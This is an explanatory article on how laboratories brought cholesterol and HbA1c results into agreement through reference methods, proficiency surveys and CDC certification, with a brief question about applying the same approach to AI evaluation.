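# How cholesterol and HbA1c results were brought into agreement across laboratories, and whether AI evaluation could do the same

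## What does it mean for laboratories to disagree about the same blood sample?

Doctors use blood tests to diagnose disease and follow its treatment. Two laboratories that test portions of the same blood sample should report the same number, but for much of the twentieth century they often did not. From the 1940s on, surveys in which many laboratories tested identical material showed that the result depended heavily on which laboratory did the test. Chemists, instrument makers and public agencies then spent decades bringing the results closer together. That work has a long history for two common tests, total cholesterol and HbA1c.

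### What the two tests measure

Cholesterol is a fatty substance that the body makes and also takes in with food. Doctors test for it because people with more cholesterol in their serum, the fluid that remains after blood clots, have higher rates of coronary heart disease. American laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and most other countries use millimoles per litre (mmol/L). One mmol/L equals 38.7 mg/dL, so 200 mg/dL is 5.17 mmol/L. *Cholesterol Measurement* (1994), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), gives an average of about 205 mg/dL for American adults at the time. US guidelines then counted 200 as borderline high and 240 as high. Fixed values like these, above or below which doctors diagnose or treat a patient, are called cutpoints.

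HbA1c, or glycated haemoglobin, is the main long-term test in diabetes. It measures the share of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached to it. Glucose in the blood attaches slowly and stays there, so the share is larger in a person whose blood glucose has been high for weeks. Because red cells live for about four months, the test reflects average glucose over the past two or three months, while an ordinary glucose test shows only the level when the blood was taken. Laboratories report the share as a percentage or, in many countries, as millimoles per mole (7.0% is about 53 mmol/mol). Westgard, a publisher of training material for laboratories, gives the American Diabetes Association's recommended value for patients as 7.0% or less.

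That target rests on the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), a nine-year American study that ended in 1993. According to NGSP, the programme that certifies HbA1c methods, the trial showed that the risk of damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves follows HbA1c closely. To use that finding, a doctor has to compare a patient's result with the trial's results. If the local laboratory's method reads a point higher than the trial's did, the comparison is misleading. In 1993, nobody had yet brought the different methods into agreement.

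### Bias and scatter

A laboratory can be wrong in two ways, and GAO separates them with a simple case. Suppose a serum sample truly holds 200 mg/dL, and an analyser gives 220 ten times running. The readings have no scatter at all, yet every one of them is 10% too high. That systematic difference between the average result and the reference value is the bias:

bias (%) = (average result − reference value) ÷ reference value × 100

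Another analyser might give 190, 192, 196, 198, 200, 200, 202, 204, 208 and 210 for the same sample. Its average is 200, so it has no bias, but any single reading may be off by several mg/dL. The usual measure of this scatter is the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the repeated results as a percentage of their mean. The standard deviation here is about 6.4 mg/dL, so the CV is about 3.2%. Repeating the test and averaging the results helps with the second analyser, but the first would still give 220.

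Real methods show both bias and scatter. The research method in *Simultaneous Quantification of Free Cholesterol, Cholesteryl Esters, and Triglycerides without Ester Hydrolysis* measured total cholesterol 10.2% below the certified values of two serum materials. That error is far too large for clinical use, but it was so consistent that the method's developers proposed removing it with one correction factor. A correction factor can't remove scatter, because the direction of the next error is unpredictable. The clinical laboratory in *The extended lipid panel assay* averaged 166.9 mg/dL in early 2019 on a serum to which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had assigned 169.4, a bias of −1.5% with a CV of 1.6%.

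A patient usually gets one reading, so what matters to the patient is how far off that one reading could be. Total error puts the two faults together:

total error = bias + 1.96 × CV

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. CDC's *Cholesterol Reference Method Laboratory Network (CRMLN)* (2022), the protocol by which manufacturers certify their cholesterol tests, allows 3% bias and 3% CV, for a total error of 8.9%. A sample of 200 mg/dL could therefore read as high as about 218. *Simultaneous point‐of‐care testing of blood lipid profile and glucose*, an evaluation of a small portable analyser, reports a cholesterol bias of −0.4% and a CV of 3.6%. Its published total error of 6.6% comes from adding the negative bias. Using the bias without its sign, as one should if errors in both directions count, gives 7.5%.

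Total error also doesn't show how much of it comes from bias and how much from scatter. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which runs the largest US laboratory surveys, calculated the share of patients that different mixtures of the two would put in the wrong cholesterol category. In CAP (2012), which rounds the multiplier 1.96 up to 2, a method with 9% bias and no scatter misclassifies 34% of patients. A method with 3% bias and 3% CV has the same total error of 9% but misclassifies 13%, because few of its results are 9% off, while the purely biased method is 9% off for every patient. With the purely biased method, a patient with a true value of 220 would get a result of about 240, the cutpoint for high cholesterol, on every visit.

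### One result and the chain behind it

When a laboratory reports a patient's cholesterol as 210 mg/dL, its analyser has mixed a little serum with reagents, whose enzymes act on the cholesterol to produce a colour, and measured how much light the colour absorbs. To convert absorbed light into mg/dL, the laboratory first measures the signal from a calibrator, a material with a known cholesterol value. If a 200 mg/dL calibrator gives a signal of 0.400 and the patient's serum gives 0.420, and the signal rises in proportion to cholesterol, the patient's value is 210 mg/dL.

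The accuracy of the patient's result depends on the value on the calibrator's label. If the vial marked 200 actually holds 190, the result comes out about 5% too high, and so does every other result in every laboratory that uses the same calibrator. The manufacturer sets the label by measuring the calibrator against its own master calibrator, whose value must come from a more accurate source.

For cholesterol, that better place is a reference method, a thoroughly tested procedure whose results serve as the standard for other methods. CDC runs one in its reference laboratory, and a network of laboratories makes it available to manufacturers, who can split samples with a network laboratory and compare results. Reference methods are too slow and costly for daily hospital work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a method that ranks above CDC's, which GAO describes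 as the definitive method. It uses isotope dilution mass spectrometry, in which chemists add a known amount of cholesterol containing heavier atoms to the sample and calculate the unknown amount from the ratio of the two forms. Pure cholesterol, which a chemist can weigh, is at the top of the chain. *Glossary* (Theodorsson, 2022), a collection of international definitions for laboratory medicine, gives the example of a frozen human serum from NIST whose cholesterol value traces back to a NIST material of known purity.

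This unbroken chain of comparisons from a routine result up to a reference method or material is called traceability. Each link adds uncertainty, so a short chain is better than a long one. Theodorsson's definitions include a warning that a traceable result may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose. The materials passed down the chain must also be commutable, meaning that they behave in each analyser as fresh patient serum does, and processed materials often are not. Even a well-calibrated method can give wrong results for particular people's blood. A CDC chemist told AACC, the American Association for Clinical Chemistry, that CDC's programme finds that good calibration clearly reduces average bias, but the bias in individual samples can remain high.

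The HbA1c chain that most American laboratories rely on ends at a different reference, the method that the DCCT used. A network of reference laboratories that NGSP oversees links their results to that method. The trial's method became the standard because doctors need to compare their patients' results with the trial's numbers.

### Checking laboratories from outside

Calibration is done inside the laboratory and the factory, while proficiency testing, also called external quality assessment, is an outside check. An organiser such as CAP divides one batch of material into many vials, posts them to the laboratories in its scheme, and grades each laboratory's result against a target. Because all the vials hold the same material, the comparison isn't affected by day-to-day changes in a person's cholesterol, for which GAO cites an average biological variation of 6.1%. Any remaining differences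 come from the measurement and from the test material.

The target value can come from a reference method or from a consensus that the organiser calculates from the participants' own results. Many schemes also use peer-group grading, which compares a laboratory with others using the same instrument rather than with a reference value. *Standardization in laboratory medicine*, an account of two years of Spanish surveys, says it is widely accepted that the best design uses fresh-frozen, commutable samples with values from reference laboratories. Such samples are harder to make and ship than freeze-dried ones.

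The CV described above is a within-laboratory CV, which a laboratory gets by repeating its own measurement. Surveys also give a between-laboratory CV, calculated from the spread of results across many laboratories. The between-laboratory CV is normally larger because each laboratory's own bias adds to the scatter. It is therefore a fair measure of disagreement, but it does not reflect a bias that all the laboratories share.

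### Why the average of many laboratories can be wrong

The average of many laboratories' measurements of a sample can still be far from the truth, because averaging does not remove an error they all share. Suppose each laboratory's error is the sum of a shared part *b* and an individual part that varies between laboratories. Averaging over *n* laboratories divides the typical size of the individual part by the square root of *n* but leaves *b* unchanged.

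The GAO report describes a study in which CAP and CDC compared 37 combinations of instrument and reagent with CDC's reference method. The 39 laboratories that used Kodak's Ektachem 400 and 700 analysers were 4.9% low as a group, so on a sample of 200 mg/dL their average would be about 190. If the individual part of the error had an illustrative CV of 4%, the average of 39 laboratories would be uncertain by about 0.6% and the average of 3,900 by less than 0.1%, but both averages would still be near 190. A laboratory in this group that reported 190 would look accurate when compared with its peers. The 18 laboratories that used another maker's system, the AM Perspective, were 6.3% high, and would have agreed with one another on about 213.

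Across the whole study, about 900 results on one fresh-frozen serum had a mean bias of only 0.1%, with a between-laboratory CV of 4.6%. The mean bias was small because the systems that read high and those that read low nearly cancelled out, which depended on which instruments the laboratories happened to own. If half of them had owned the Kodak analysers, the overall average would have dropped by more than 2%. No one could have known that the average was right without a reference value to compare it with.

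### Standardization and harmonization

If the aim is only agreement, laboratories can reach it in two ways. Standardization ties results to a reference method or material, as with cholesterol. Harmonization, in the narrow sense, is for tests that have no such reference. *Harmonization as a method for standardization in Laboratory Medicine* (Theodorsson, 2022) describes a procedure in which manufacturers all measure the same patient samples, an agreed protocol assigns each sample a value, and each manufacturer corrects its calibration until its results match. *Standardization and Harmonization* (Theodorsson, 2017) uses the word more broadly for any effort to make results comparable, including standardization and even how a nurse draws the blood. From here on, harmonization has the narrow sense unless otherwise noted.

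Harmonized laboratories can agree with one another and still share a bias, and without a reference value no one can detect it. For many decisions this does little harm, as long as doctors set their cutpoints on the same scale. But a harmonized scale is hard to preserve, because the patient samples it relies on run out or spoil, and their replacements may not match exactly. A chemist can purify and weigh cholesterol again in thirty years and recover the old scale. Theodorsson prefers standardization wherever possible for that reason.

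Evaluators, the organisations that test artificial intelligence models and report the scores, have a similar task, since several may measure the same model. Could reference methods, reference laboratories and shared samples bring their scores into agreement, as they did for cholesterol and HbA1c?

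## How far apart were laboratories when surveys first compared them?

American pathologists began comparing laboratories' results on a large scale in the 1940s, and British and Canadian chemists soon followed. Much of the easily available information about these surveys comes from later papers, which differ on some details.

### The surveys of 1946 to 1963

In 1946 F. William Sunderman, a Pennsylvania pathologist, and W. P. Belk had volunteer laboratories in Pennsylvania and neighbouring states test the same samples, and they published the results in 1947. About 35% of the results were satisfactory, about 50% were unsatisfactory and 15% were gross errors, according to the 2022 review *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*. Sources differ on the survey's size. The 2022 review gives about 60 laboratories and nine substances, while Eckfeldt's *Proficiency Testing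 Schemes and Traceability* gives 59 laboratories, 24 samples and seven substances. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) gives 12 samples.

The review describes the samples as solutions in water, which are easier to test than serum because they contain no proteins or fats to interfere with the chemistry. Even so, only 35% of the results were acceptable. That figure is hard to compare with later pass rates because it depends on the limits Belk and Sunderman set, and chemists had no common rule for acceptable error.

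The College of American Pathologists (CAP) then planned a national survey of 100 to 200 laboratories. By 1949 the plan had grown to 650, of which about 500 sent back results. Each laboratory received solutions of glucose, urea, chloride and calcium in water, and of cholesterol in chloroform, at two concentrations. *First CAP Chemistry Survey* reports that the results varied so much that CAP's governors delayed publication until they had found ways to improve performance. The governors also feared that people would misread the figures and use them against pathologists. In Connecticut, *The accuracy of certain common chemical determinations* (Snavely and Golden, 1951) reported on a second survey of routine tests.

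In 1952, Wootton and King of the Royal Postgraduate School of Medicine in London sent portions of one serum to laboratories for a calcium test. They compared whether the laboratories judged the calcium low, normal or high, since a doctor would act on that judgment. Half called it normal, a quarter high and a quarter low, according to Whitehead's *Assessing the Analytical Quality of the Clinical Laboratory* (1980). A patient with that serum might have been sent home by one hospital and investigated for a gland disorder at another.

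*A study of the accuracy and precision of clinical chemistry determinations* (Tonks, 1963) surveyed 170 Canadian laboratories. According to the summary in *Clinical Laboratory Performance Analysis Using Proficiency Test Statistics* (Finkel and Rowen, 1973), Tonks concluded that many lacked both accuracy and precision. He recommended that every laboratory test control serums regularly and take part in periodic surveys, because only an outside comparison gives a laboratory an unbiased view of its work.

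### How much error to allow

Tonks also proposed a rule for deciding which results were good enough. As Elion-Gerritzen (1978), in *Requirements for Analytical Performance in Clinical Chemistry*, states it, a laboratory's error should not exceed a quarter of the normal range, the span of values found in healthy people:

allowable error = ± ¼ × (upper limit of normal − lower limit of normal)

If the normal range for sodium is 135 to 145 mmol/L, the rule allows an error of a quarter of that range, which is 2.5 mmol/L, or about 1.8% of the midpoint. If the range for cholesterol is 150 to 250 mg/dL, the rule allows 25 mg/dL, or 12.5%. Healthy people differ much more in cholesterol than in sodium, so a cholesterol test can be much less exact and still separate an unusual person from the rest.

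A quarter of the normal range is about one standard deviation of the differences between healthy people, because the range usually covers 95% of them, or about four standard deviations. For 95% of a laboratory's results to fall within that limit, the standard deviation of its measurements can be at most about half the standard deviation between people. Elion-Gerritzen gives the same ratio of 2 to 1.

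Other chemists wanted stricter ratios. Barnett, an American pathologist, suggested between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1, and CDC settled on 4 to 1 for its own proficiency testing. Barnett also drew up limits from the opinions of clinicians and laboratory specialists. Cotlove and his colleagues argued that precision should be judged against the variation within one person over time, since doctors often compare a patient's result with the same patient's last one. That variation is usually smaller than the variation between people, so this standard is harder to meet. Elion-Gerritzen doubted that many physicians would value the precision it required for sodium.

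A survey's pass rate therefore depends on its limits for an acceptable result as well as on the laboratories. In the mid-1960s, New York City's health department accepted results within two standard deviations of the average of its reference laboratories, so the test became easier the more those laboratories' results varied. In Finkel and Rowen's summary, about half of the laboratories were fair in clinical chemistry, and the rest were split equally between excellent and unsatisfactory. In 1967 the director of CDC told Congress that 25% of all clinical laboratory analyses were so far off that they were medically useless. His testimony helped pass a law requiring laboratories that did business across state lines to be licensed and take part in proficiency testing.

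### Where the scatter came from

One source of disagreement was the calibration standards. Laboratories often made their own, so a weighing error in one laboratory shifted all of its results. The CAP responded to its first survey by offering ready-made standard solutions in 1951.

Results also depended on the method. Whitehead, who ran the British national survey scheme, which began in 1969, reports glucose results for one sample tested by 363 laboratories. The overall average was 3.66 mmol/L. Laboratories using one type of automatic analyser averaged 3.52, while those using an automated version of an older technique, which measures the reducing power of glucose, averaged 3.91, a gap of about 11% of the overall average. Reduction methods can read high because other substances in blood react in the same way.

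Differences in method explain only part of the disagreement, however. The between-laboratory CV was 9.3% for all methods together, but among laboratories that used the same method it still ranged from 6.7%, for the enzyme glucose oxidase on an automatic analyser, to 12.6%, for the same enzyme used by hand.

Many American laboratories were also using poor techniques. *A Proficiency Test Assessment of Clinical Laboratory Capability in the United States* (Finkel and Miller, 1973) reports the results of sending samples to about 1,000 volunteer laboratories for the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST. Only 5.9% used the cholesterol technique that performed best, and only 12.9% used the best one for glucose. Automated methods were at least as accurate as manual ones and much more precise. Large laboratories, which were more likely to have the machines, tended to do better than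 small ones. In the British scheme, the smallest laboratories had an average error score of 83 and the largest had 61. Finkel and Rowen found no difference in performance between American laboratories whose supervisors had doctorates, bachelor's degrees or no degree.

In the calcium survey, the laboratories' normal ranges differed as well as their measurements. When Elion-Gerritzen surveyed hospital laboratories in the 1970s, she asked whether their normal values came from the literature or an instrument manual, from their own measurements of healthy people, or from an estimate. The source of the range can matter as much as the measurement. Suppose a laboratory's calcium method reads 5% high. If the laboratory set its range by testing healthy people with that method, the range is also 5% high and patients are still classified correctly. If it copied the range from a textbook, it will call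 too many patients high. A range measured locally can therefore hide a bias, but only while the patient stays with one laboratory and the doctor uses no outside cutpoint.

Bilirubin measurements show how stable such biases can be. Bilirubin is a yellow pigment from the breakdown of haemoglobin. Too much can damage a newborn's brain, and doctors use the measured level to decide on treatment. In *Interlaboratory variability of bilirubin measurements*, a study from the 1990s, 14 laboratories measured freeze-dried cattle serum at three concentrations over eight months. Four laboratories were consistently low at every concentration, six were consistently high, and four stayed within 4% of the target. On the sample with a target of 253 µmol/L, results ran from 208 to 316 but averaged 260, less than 3% too high. Processed cattle serum may exaggerate the differences between methods on babies' blood.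 Even so, Hulzebos, Camara and colleagues still call for better standardization in *Bilirubin measurements in neonates* (2024), so that newborns receive the same treatment everywhere.

### Did surveys alone improve performance?

Organisers hoped that laboratories would correct themselves once they saw how they compared with others. The British scheme began in July 1969 with 200 laboratories and had 420 by 1980. About twenty times a year, Whitehead's group in Birmingham posted them a serum for 15 common tests and returned the results within ten days. Participation was voluntary and confidential. From about 1977, a panel of laboratory workers wrote to poor performers and offered help.

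To follow progress, Whitehead devised a score that he called the variance index:

variance index = (% difference from the method mean ÷ chosen CV) × 100

The method mean is the average result from laboratories that use the same method, and the sign of the difference is ignored. The chosen CV is the lowest that the scheme recorded for that test in its first two years. Whitehead kept it fixed so that scores from different years were comparable. The chosen CV was 1.6% for sodium, 7.6% for cholesterol and 19.2% for bilirubin. Lower scores are better. If laboratories using a cholesterol method average 200 mg/dL and one of them reports 215, its result is 7.5% above the mean and scores about 99.

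By 1980 the average score had fallen to about 60% of its 1972 level. Whitehead thought there were probably two reasons. Laboratories had changed methods (a quarter measured glucose by manual reduction in 1972, and none did by 1979), and they had become more precise with methods they already used, such as the flame test for sodium and potassium. He believed the surveys had helped persuade laboratories to switch, but he had no laboratories outside the scheme for comparison, and better instruments were reaching hospitals anyway.

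The variance index is also a form of peer-group grading, so it misses any bias that all users of a method share. Whitehead replied to critics that the method means for sodium, potassium, chloride and calcium were very close to values from definitive methods. He did not claim this for cholesterol, and he agreed that values from reference laboratories suited some tests better, including enzymes.

The American evidence looks less favourable at first. Finkel and Rowen studied the first two years of CDC's compulsory programme, from July 1969, with data on 268 licensed laboratories and several hundred volunteers. CDC sent samples every three months, usually one each at a high, medium and low concentration. Finkel and Rowen calculated each result's percentage difference from the reference laboratories' average, so a laboratory that reported 185 mg/dL of cholesterol against a target of 166.5 was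 11% high. They then averaged these differences by how long the laboratories had been in the programme. The average difference did not change significantly over time for any of the tests.

The same analysis also found that the scatter between laboratories shrank for most tests, and that it often shrank more among the volunteers. Creatinine and red cell counts were exceptions in the licensed group. This matters because the average difference in their study kept its sign, so high and low laboratories cancelled out, and it could stay near zero while individual laboratories improved a great deal. A fairer measure of the typical error combines the two parts:

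typical error = √(average difference² + standard deviation²)

In a hypothetical case where the average difference stays at −2% while the standard deviation falls from 10% to 7%, the typical error falls from 10.2% to 7.3%. Finkel and Rowen were right that there was little meaningful change in "the average level of performance" for the group, but their conclusion understates the improvement at individual laboratories. Their finding on scatter agrees with Whitehead's because his index also measures scatter, within each method group.

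Neither study shows that the surveys caused the improvement. Finkel and Rowen had to assume that laboratories that joined late were as good as those that joined early, although the groups at least tripled in size over the two years. They also found conflicting results elsewhere. CAP's data showed a significant improvement over 20 years, while New York City's showed none between 1964 and 1968.

Finkel and Miller came closer to a controlled comparison, since their volunteers included laboratories inside and outside CDC's programme. In chemistry, the laboratories under CDC testing did no better than other large laboratories. In microbiology, they misidentified 7.6% of bacterial samples, against 16.5% for other large laboratories, a difference Finkel and Miller credited to CDC's testing. This is weak evidence that testing helped in microbiology or that it made no difference in chemistry, because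 the laboratories had volunteered, some of the comparison group took part in other testing programmes, and nobody had measured either group before the testing began.

Laboratories also knew which samples came from the surveys. Finkel and Rowen describe laboratories that could put their most experienced staff on a survey sample, and some that sent part of it to another laboratory to confirm the answer. The surveys therefore measured a laboratory's best work, which may be much better than its routine work. A 1988 American law required laboratories to treat survey samples like patient samples, but Peterson and colleagues note that a survey vial often still looks different and needs its own entry in the computer system.

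Peterson and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for CDC in 2008, found that failure rates fall as laboratories gain experience with surveys. Some of the decline comes from practice with the forms and samples, some from poor laboratories that stop offering a test, and some from real repairs. In one CAP study, half of the investigations into repeated failures found and corrected a technical problem, such as a fault in an instrument or method, and only 4.4% of the failures were due to the survey's format or materials. Yet Peterson and colleagues knew of no study that clearly showed that taking part reduced errors on patients' samples. They recommended following the same laboratories for years and comparing their survey results with their errors on patients. In 2022 Plebani, in *Internal quality control and external quality assurance*, still asked whether laboratories kept up such checks "by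 tradition" or because they worked.

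## How was cholesterol testing tied to one reference method, and how far did bias fall?

Heart-disease studies that followed thousands of people in several cities had to combine cholesterol results from different laboratories, whereas a hospital could compare each patient with its own normal range. In the 1950s American researchers running such studies sent one another portions of serum and got widely different results. According to Morris (2015), in *The clinical impact of assay standardization and traceability*, they raised the problem at a conference in 1957, and a cooperative standardization programme followed.

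Such disagreement can hide a real effect. Suppose people in one town average 240 mg/dL and have many heart attacks, while people in another average 200 and have few. If the first town's laboratory reads 10% low and the second's reads 8% high, both towns appear to average 216, and cholesterol seems unrelated to heart attacks. The National Heart Institute, now the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), concluded that many heart studies had failed because of poor cholesterol measurements, and in 1961 it began working with CDC. By 1965 CDC was helping 65 laboratories in the United States and 18 abroad.

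### The Abell-Kendall method

The researchers chose a chemical method named after two of its developers, Abell and Kendall. CDC's *Reference Methods* describes the agency's modified version, which has four main steps:

1. The chemist adds potassium hydroxide in alcohol to the serum. Much of the cholesterol in serum is bound to fatty acids, and this step frees it.
2. The chemist adds hexane, a solvent that draws out the cholesterol and leaves the proteins behind.
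3. The chemist takes a measured portion of the hexane and evaporates it.
4. The chemist adds a mixture of acetic anhydride, acetic acid and sulphuric acid, which forms a coloured product with the cholesterol, and measures how much light the colour absorbs.

CDC calibrates the method with SRM 911, a pure cholesterol that NIST supplies in certified batches. The hexane step slows the method but makes it dependable, because it separates the cholesterol from most of the serum before the colour forms. Routine enzyme tests work directly on the serum, so they are more prone to interference.

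On the same samples, the Abell-Kendall method gives results about 1.5% higher than NIST's isotope dilution method, which ranks above it. Myers, Kimberly and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Method Laboratory Network for Cholesterol*, attribute perhaps more than half of the gap to related substances, some from plants in the diet, that the Abell-Kendall method measures along with cholesterol but the NIST method does not.

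CDC kept the older scale because the difference is small and consistent. The studies behind the American cutpoints had also used laboratories that CDC had standardized, so the cutpoints of 200 and 240 mg/dL are Abell-Kendall values. A serum that measures 200 mg/dL by NIST's method would measure about 203 by CDC's. A manufacturer that matched NIST exactly would therefore have a bias of about −1.5% against CDC, half the 3% the cholesterol programme allows.

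### Frozen serum and the Lipid Standardization Program

CDC uses frozen serum to pass its scale on to other laboratories. Its staff pool serum from donors to reach the concentrations they want, filter it, seal it in glass vials and store it at −60 °C or colder. Each pool lasts about two years. The reference laboratory measures each pool four times in each of 12 runs and uses the average of the 48 results as the pool's value.

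CDC gives the method's CV as 1% or less. If the errors in the 48 results are independent, a CV of 1% leaves an uncertainty of about 0.14% in the average (1% ÷ √48). If all four results in a run share the same error, the uncertainty is about 0.29% (1% ÷ √12), because only the number of runs counts. Both figures are small compared with 3%. Drift is a greater risk, because CDC assigns a value to each new pool when the old one runs out, and a slow change in the method would affect the value assigned to every later pool. To guard against this, CDC calibrates with pure cholesterol and periodically compares its results with NIST's.

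The Lipid Standardization Program uses the frozen pools to test laboratories, mainly those that do research on heart disease. CDC's *Standardization Process* describes two phases. A new laboratory first takes a qualifying survey, and if it misses the limits it must correct the fault and take another. It then enters quarterly monitoring, where it measures six vials a week for 12 weeks in the same runs as its clinical samples, without knowing the vials' values. It counts as standardized if neither its bias nor its CV exceeds 3%.

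A survey sample tested once gives a single error, which could come from wrong calibration or a problem that day. With 72 results over 12 weeks, CDC can tell bias from scatter and check whether the bias changes between runs or concentrations. AACC's *What are the steps of CDC’s standardization process?* describes a case in which the weekly data revealed a small shift in one manufacturer's calibration, and the manufacturer corrected it before it affected patients.

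*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Lipid Standardization in the United States* (Hoerger, Wittenborn and Young, 2011) reports yearly results for newly enrolled laboratories. Their average absolute bias was 1.88% in 1999 and 1.16% in 2007, and no survey had a CV above 3%. But there were only 4 to 60 surveys a year, and the laboratories were mostly research laboratories that had chosen to take part.

### Where the 8.9% goal comes from

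In the 1980s cholesterol testing spread from research to ordinary medical care. A large trial completed in 1984 showed that a cholesterol-lowering drug reduced heart attacks. The next year NHLBI started the National Cholesterol Education Program to encourage Americans to have their cholesterol measured. The programme's laboratory panel reported in 1988 that the quality of testing was inadequate, and recommended that every laboratory keep its bias within 3% of the true value and its CV at 3% or less.

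Put into the total-error formula, these two limits give the 8.9% goal (3% + 1.96 × 3%).

For example, a method at both limits might read 3% high on average, with a standard deviation of 3%. About 2.5% of its results will then be more than 8.9% too high, because an error of +8.9% is 1.96 standard deviations above the method's average. Almost none will be more than 8.9% too low, because an error of −8.9% is nearly four standard deviations below that average. Without the bias, 95% of the method's results would be within 5.9% of the true value.

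For a true value of 240 mg/dL, 8.9% is about 21 mg/dL in either direction. The panel had earlier set a goal of 14.2% and wanted laboratories to reach 8.9% by 1992. The legal limit for proficiency testing is slightly looser, at 10%.

A method can meet the total-error goal and still exceed one of the limits on bias and CV that the goal is based on. A method with no bias and a CV of 4.5% has a total error of 8.8%, which meets the goal, but its CV is well over the 3% limit. CDC therefore judges bias and CV separately when it certifies a method, and calculates the total error only for information.

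### A network of reference laboratories

The Lipid Standardization Program was too small to reach every hospital. Myers and colleagues estimate that 157,000 sites in the United States did laboratory testing, far more than one reference laboratory could compare itself with. Freeze-dried materials gave misleading results in many of the new enzyme tests, so CDC could not rely on mailing processed serum to these sites and needed comparisons on fresh patient samples.

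But only a limited number of companies made the instruments and reagents, so if CDC helped those companies calibrate correctly, the laboratories that bought from them would be calibrated correctly too. In 1989 CDC set up the Cholesterol Reference Method Laboratory Network to "clone" its method in other laboratories, which could then compare samples with manufacturers. The network began with nine American laboratories, and by 2000 it had five in the United States and six abroad.

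Since each manufacturer's calibration may depend on a single network laboratory, any bias in that laboratory would carry over to every instrument it certified. CDC therefore sent the network laboratories serum with undisclosed values every month, and from March 1993 it required them to agree with its own results within 1.0%. The 2000 paper gives the CV limit as 2.0%, while the 2004 certification protocol and Morris give 1%, so CDC may have tightened it in between. A laboratory that missed the limits repeatedly, or on two samples in the same month, had to stop offering the reference method until it corrected the fault.

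The network's results were very close to CDC's. Myers and colleagues report that from December 1995 to February 2000, the laboratories met the bias limit 97% of the time and the CV limit 99% of the time. Their average bias was 0.01% and their average CV was 0.33%, which would meet either version of the limit. High and low results cancel out in the average bias, so the spread is more informative. The 1,530 survey results had a standard deviation of 0.45%, and nine out of ten were within 0.7% of CDC's value, or about 1.4 mg/dL at a concentration of 200 mg/dL.

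### How a laboratory or manufacturer earns a certificate

A clinical laboratory earns a certificate by splitting fresh patient samples with a network laboratory. CDC's *Certification Protocol for Clinical Laboratories* (2004) requires at least six samples, with two between 100 and 200 mg/dL, two between 200 and 240, and two above 240. The clinical laboratory measures each sample twice on three separate days, then sends its results and frozen portions of the same serum to the network laboratory. The network laboratory starts measuring only after it receives the results, so the clinical laboratory can't see the reference values first.

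The network laboratory fits a straight line to the pairs of results and uses it to calculate the bias at the two cutpoints. Suppose the line is

test result = 4 + 0.99 × reference value

The test would give 202 at 200 mg/dL, a bias of 1.0%, and 241.6 at 240 mg/dL, a bias of about 0.7%, both within the 3% limit. The laboratory's CV must also be within 3%, and so must its average bias, both with the signs included and with them ignored. A test that reads 6% high on half the samples and 6% low on the other half has an average bias of zero, but it fails because the average is 6% when the signs are ignored. CDC allows an extra 0.3% on the limit for bias because the network laboratories' own results vary by about that much.

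Manufacturers face a longer test than clinical laboratories. CDC's *Total Cholesterol Certification Protocol for Manufacturers* (2004) requires at least 40 fresh samples, measured over 20 runs. The certificate lasts two years, compared with six months for laboratories, and applies to one combination of instrument, reagent batch and calibrator batch. The protocol checks a method's calibration, not its robustness, so manufacturers test instruments in peak condition on samples without substances known to interfere. A certified method can still give wrong results in a hospital that maintains its analyser badly, or for a patient whose blood contains an interfering substance.

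Many laboratories failed at first. GAO reports that 58% of the 170 that applied in 1991 passed, as did 79% of the 167 that applied in 1992. Improvement seems to have been slower later. Hoerger and colleagues report that 18% of 467 comparisons had a bias above 3% in 2000, and 12% of 408 did in 2009. These laboratories were volunteers trying to pass, so laboratories in general may have been further off.

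### How far the numbers fell

Hoerger and colleagues compared CAP's much larger surveys from 1985 and 2009, each with more than 4,700 laboratories. The average bias of the method groups, weighted by the number of laboratories in each, fell from 4.45% to 1.67%. The average CV within the groups fell from 5.2% to 2.2%. In 1985, 15 of the 30 groups had a bias above 3%, and in 2009 only 1 of 20 did. Putting the average bias and CV into the total-error formula gives about 14.6% for 1985 and 6.0% for 2009, compared with the goal of 8.9%.

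The comparison has two weaknesses. Hoerger and colleagues had no CDC value for either sample, so they measured each group's bias against the average of all the methods, which would hide any error that most methods shared. The samples also did not closely resemble patients' serum, so some of the apparent bias may come from the material. The fall in CV is more trustworthy because processed material is less likely to affect it.

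In other surveys, from 2000 to 2006, CDC measured CAP's samples with its own method, and these samples were relatively free of the problem with processed material. GAO describes an earlier study in which CAP and CDC tested 37 methods on fresh-frozen serum. The biases GAO lists average about 2.3% when weighted by the number of laboratories.

| Survey | Bias measured against | Average bias, ignoring sign | CV between laboratories | Groups with bias above 3% |
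|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP, 1985 | all-method average | 4.45% | 5.2% | 15 of 30 |
| CAP and CDC, published 1993 | CDC method | about 2.3% | 4.6% (all methods together) | 13 of 37 |
| CAP, 2000 | CDC method | 1.18% | 2.5% | 4 of 34 |
| CAP, 2003 | CDC method | 1.89% | 2.5% | 7 of 25 |
| CAP, 2006 | CDC method | 0.69% | 2.4% | 1 of 21 |
| CAP, 2009 | all-method average | 1.67% | 2.2% | 1 of 20 |

The rows that use CDC's method are the best evidence of how far bias fell. They suggest a drop from about 2.3% around 1990 to 0.7% in 2006, or from about 5 mg/dL to 1.4 mg/dL on a sample of 200. That is a smaller drop than the 1985 and 2009 surveys suggest, but it shows results moving closer to a known value. Bias was higher in 2003 than in 2000, but Hoerger and colleagues used only one sample from each year, so one awkward sample could account for the difference.

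These surveys may also make American testing as a whole look better than it was. GAO points out that most participants in CAP's survey were hospital laboratories, while nearly 59% of the laboratories that had registered with the government by 1993 were in doctors' offices.

### What the programme caused

Much of the improvement came before the network existed. GAO reports that the between-laboratory CV for cholesterol in CAP's surveys fell from 23.7% in 1949 to 18.5% in 1969, 11.1% in 1980 and 6.4% in 1983, then stayed at about 6% until 1990. Morris gives almost the same percentages as the share of patients who received a wrong diagnosis, but GAO's reading is more plausible because it comes from the laboratory panel's reports. CDC had been running its programme for research laboratories since the 1960s, but the large fall in ordinary laboratories came as they adopted automatic analysers and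 enzyme tests, which had less scatter whether or not anyone had checked their calibration.

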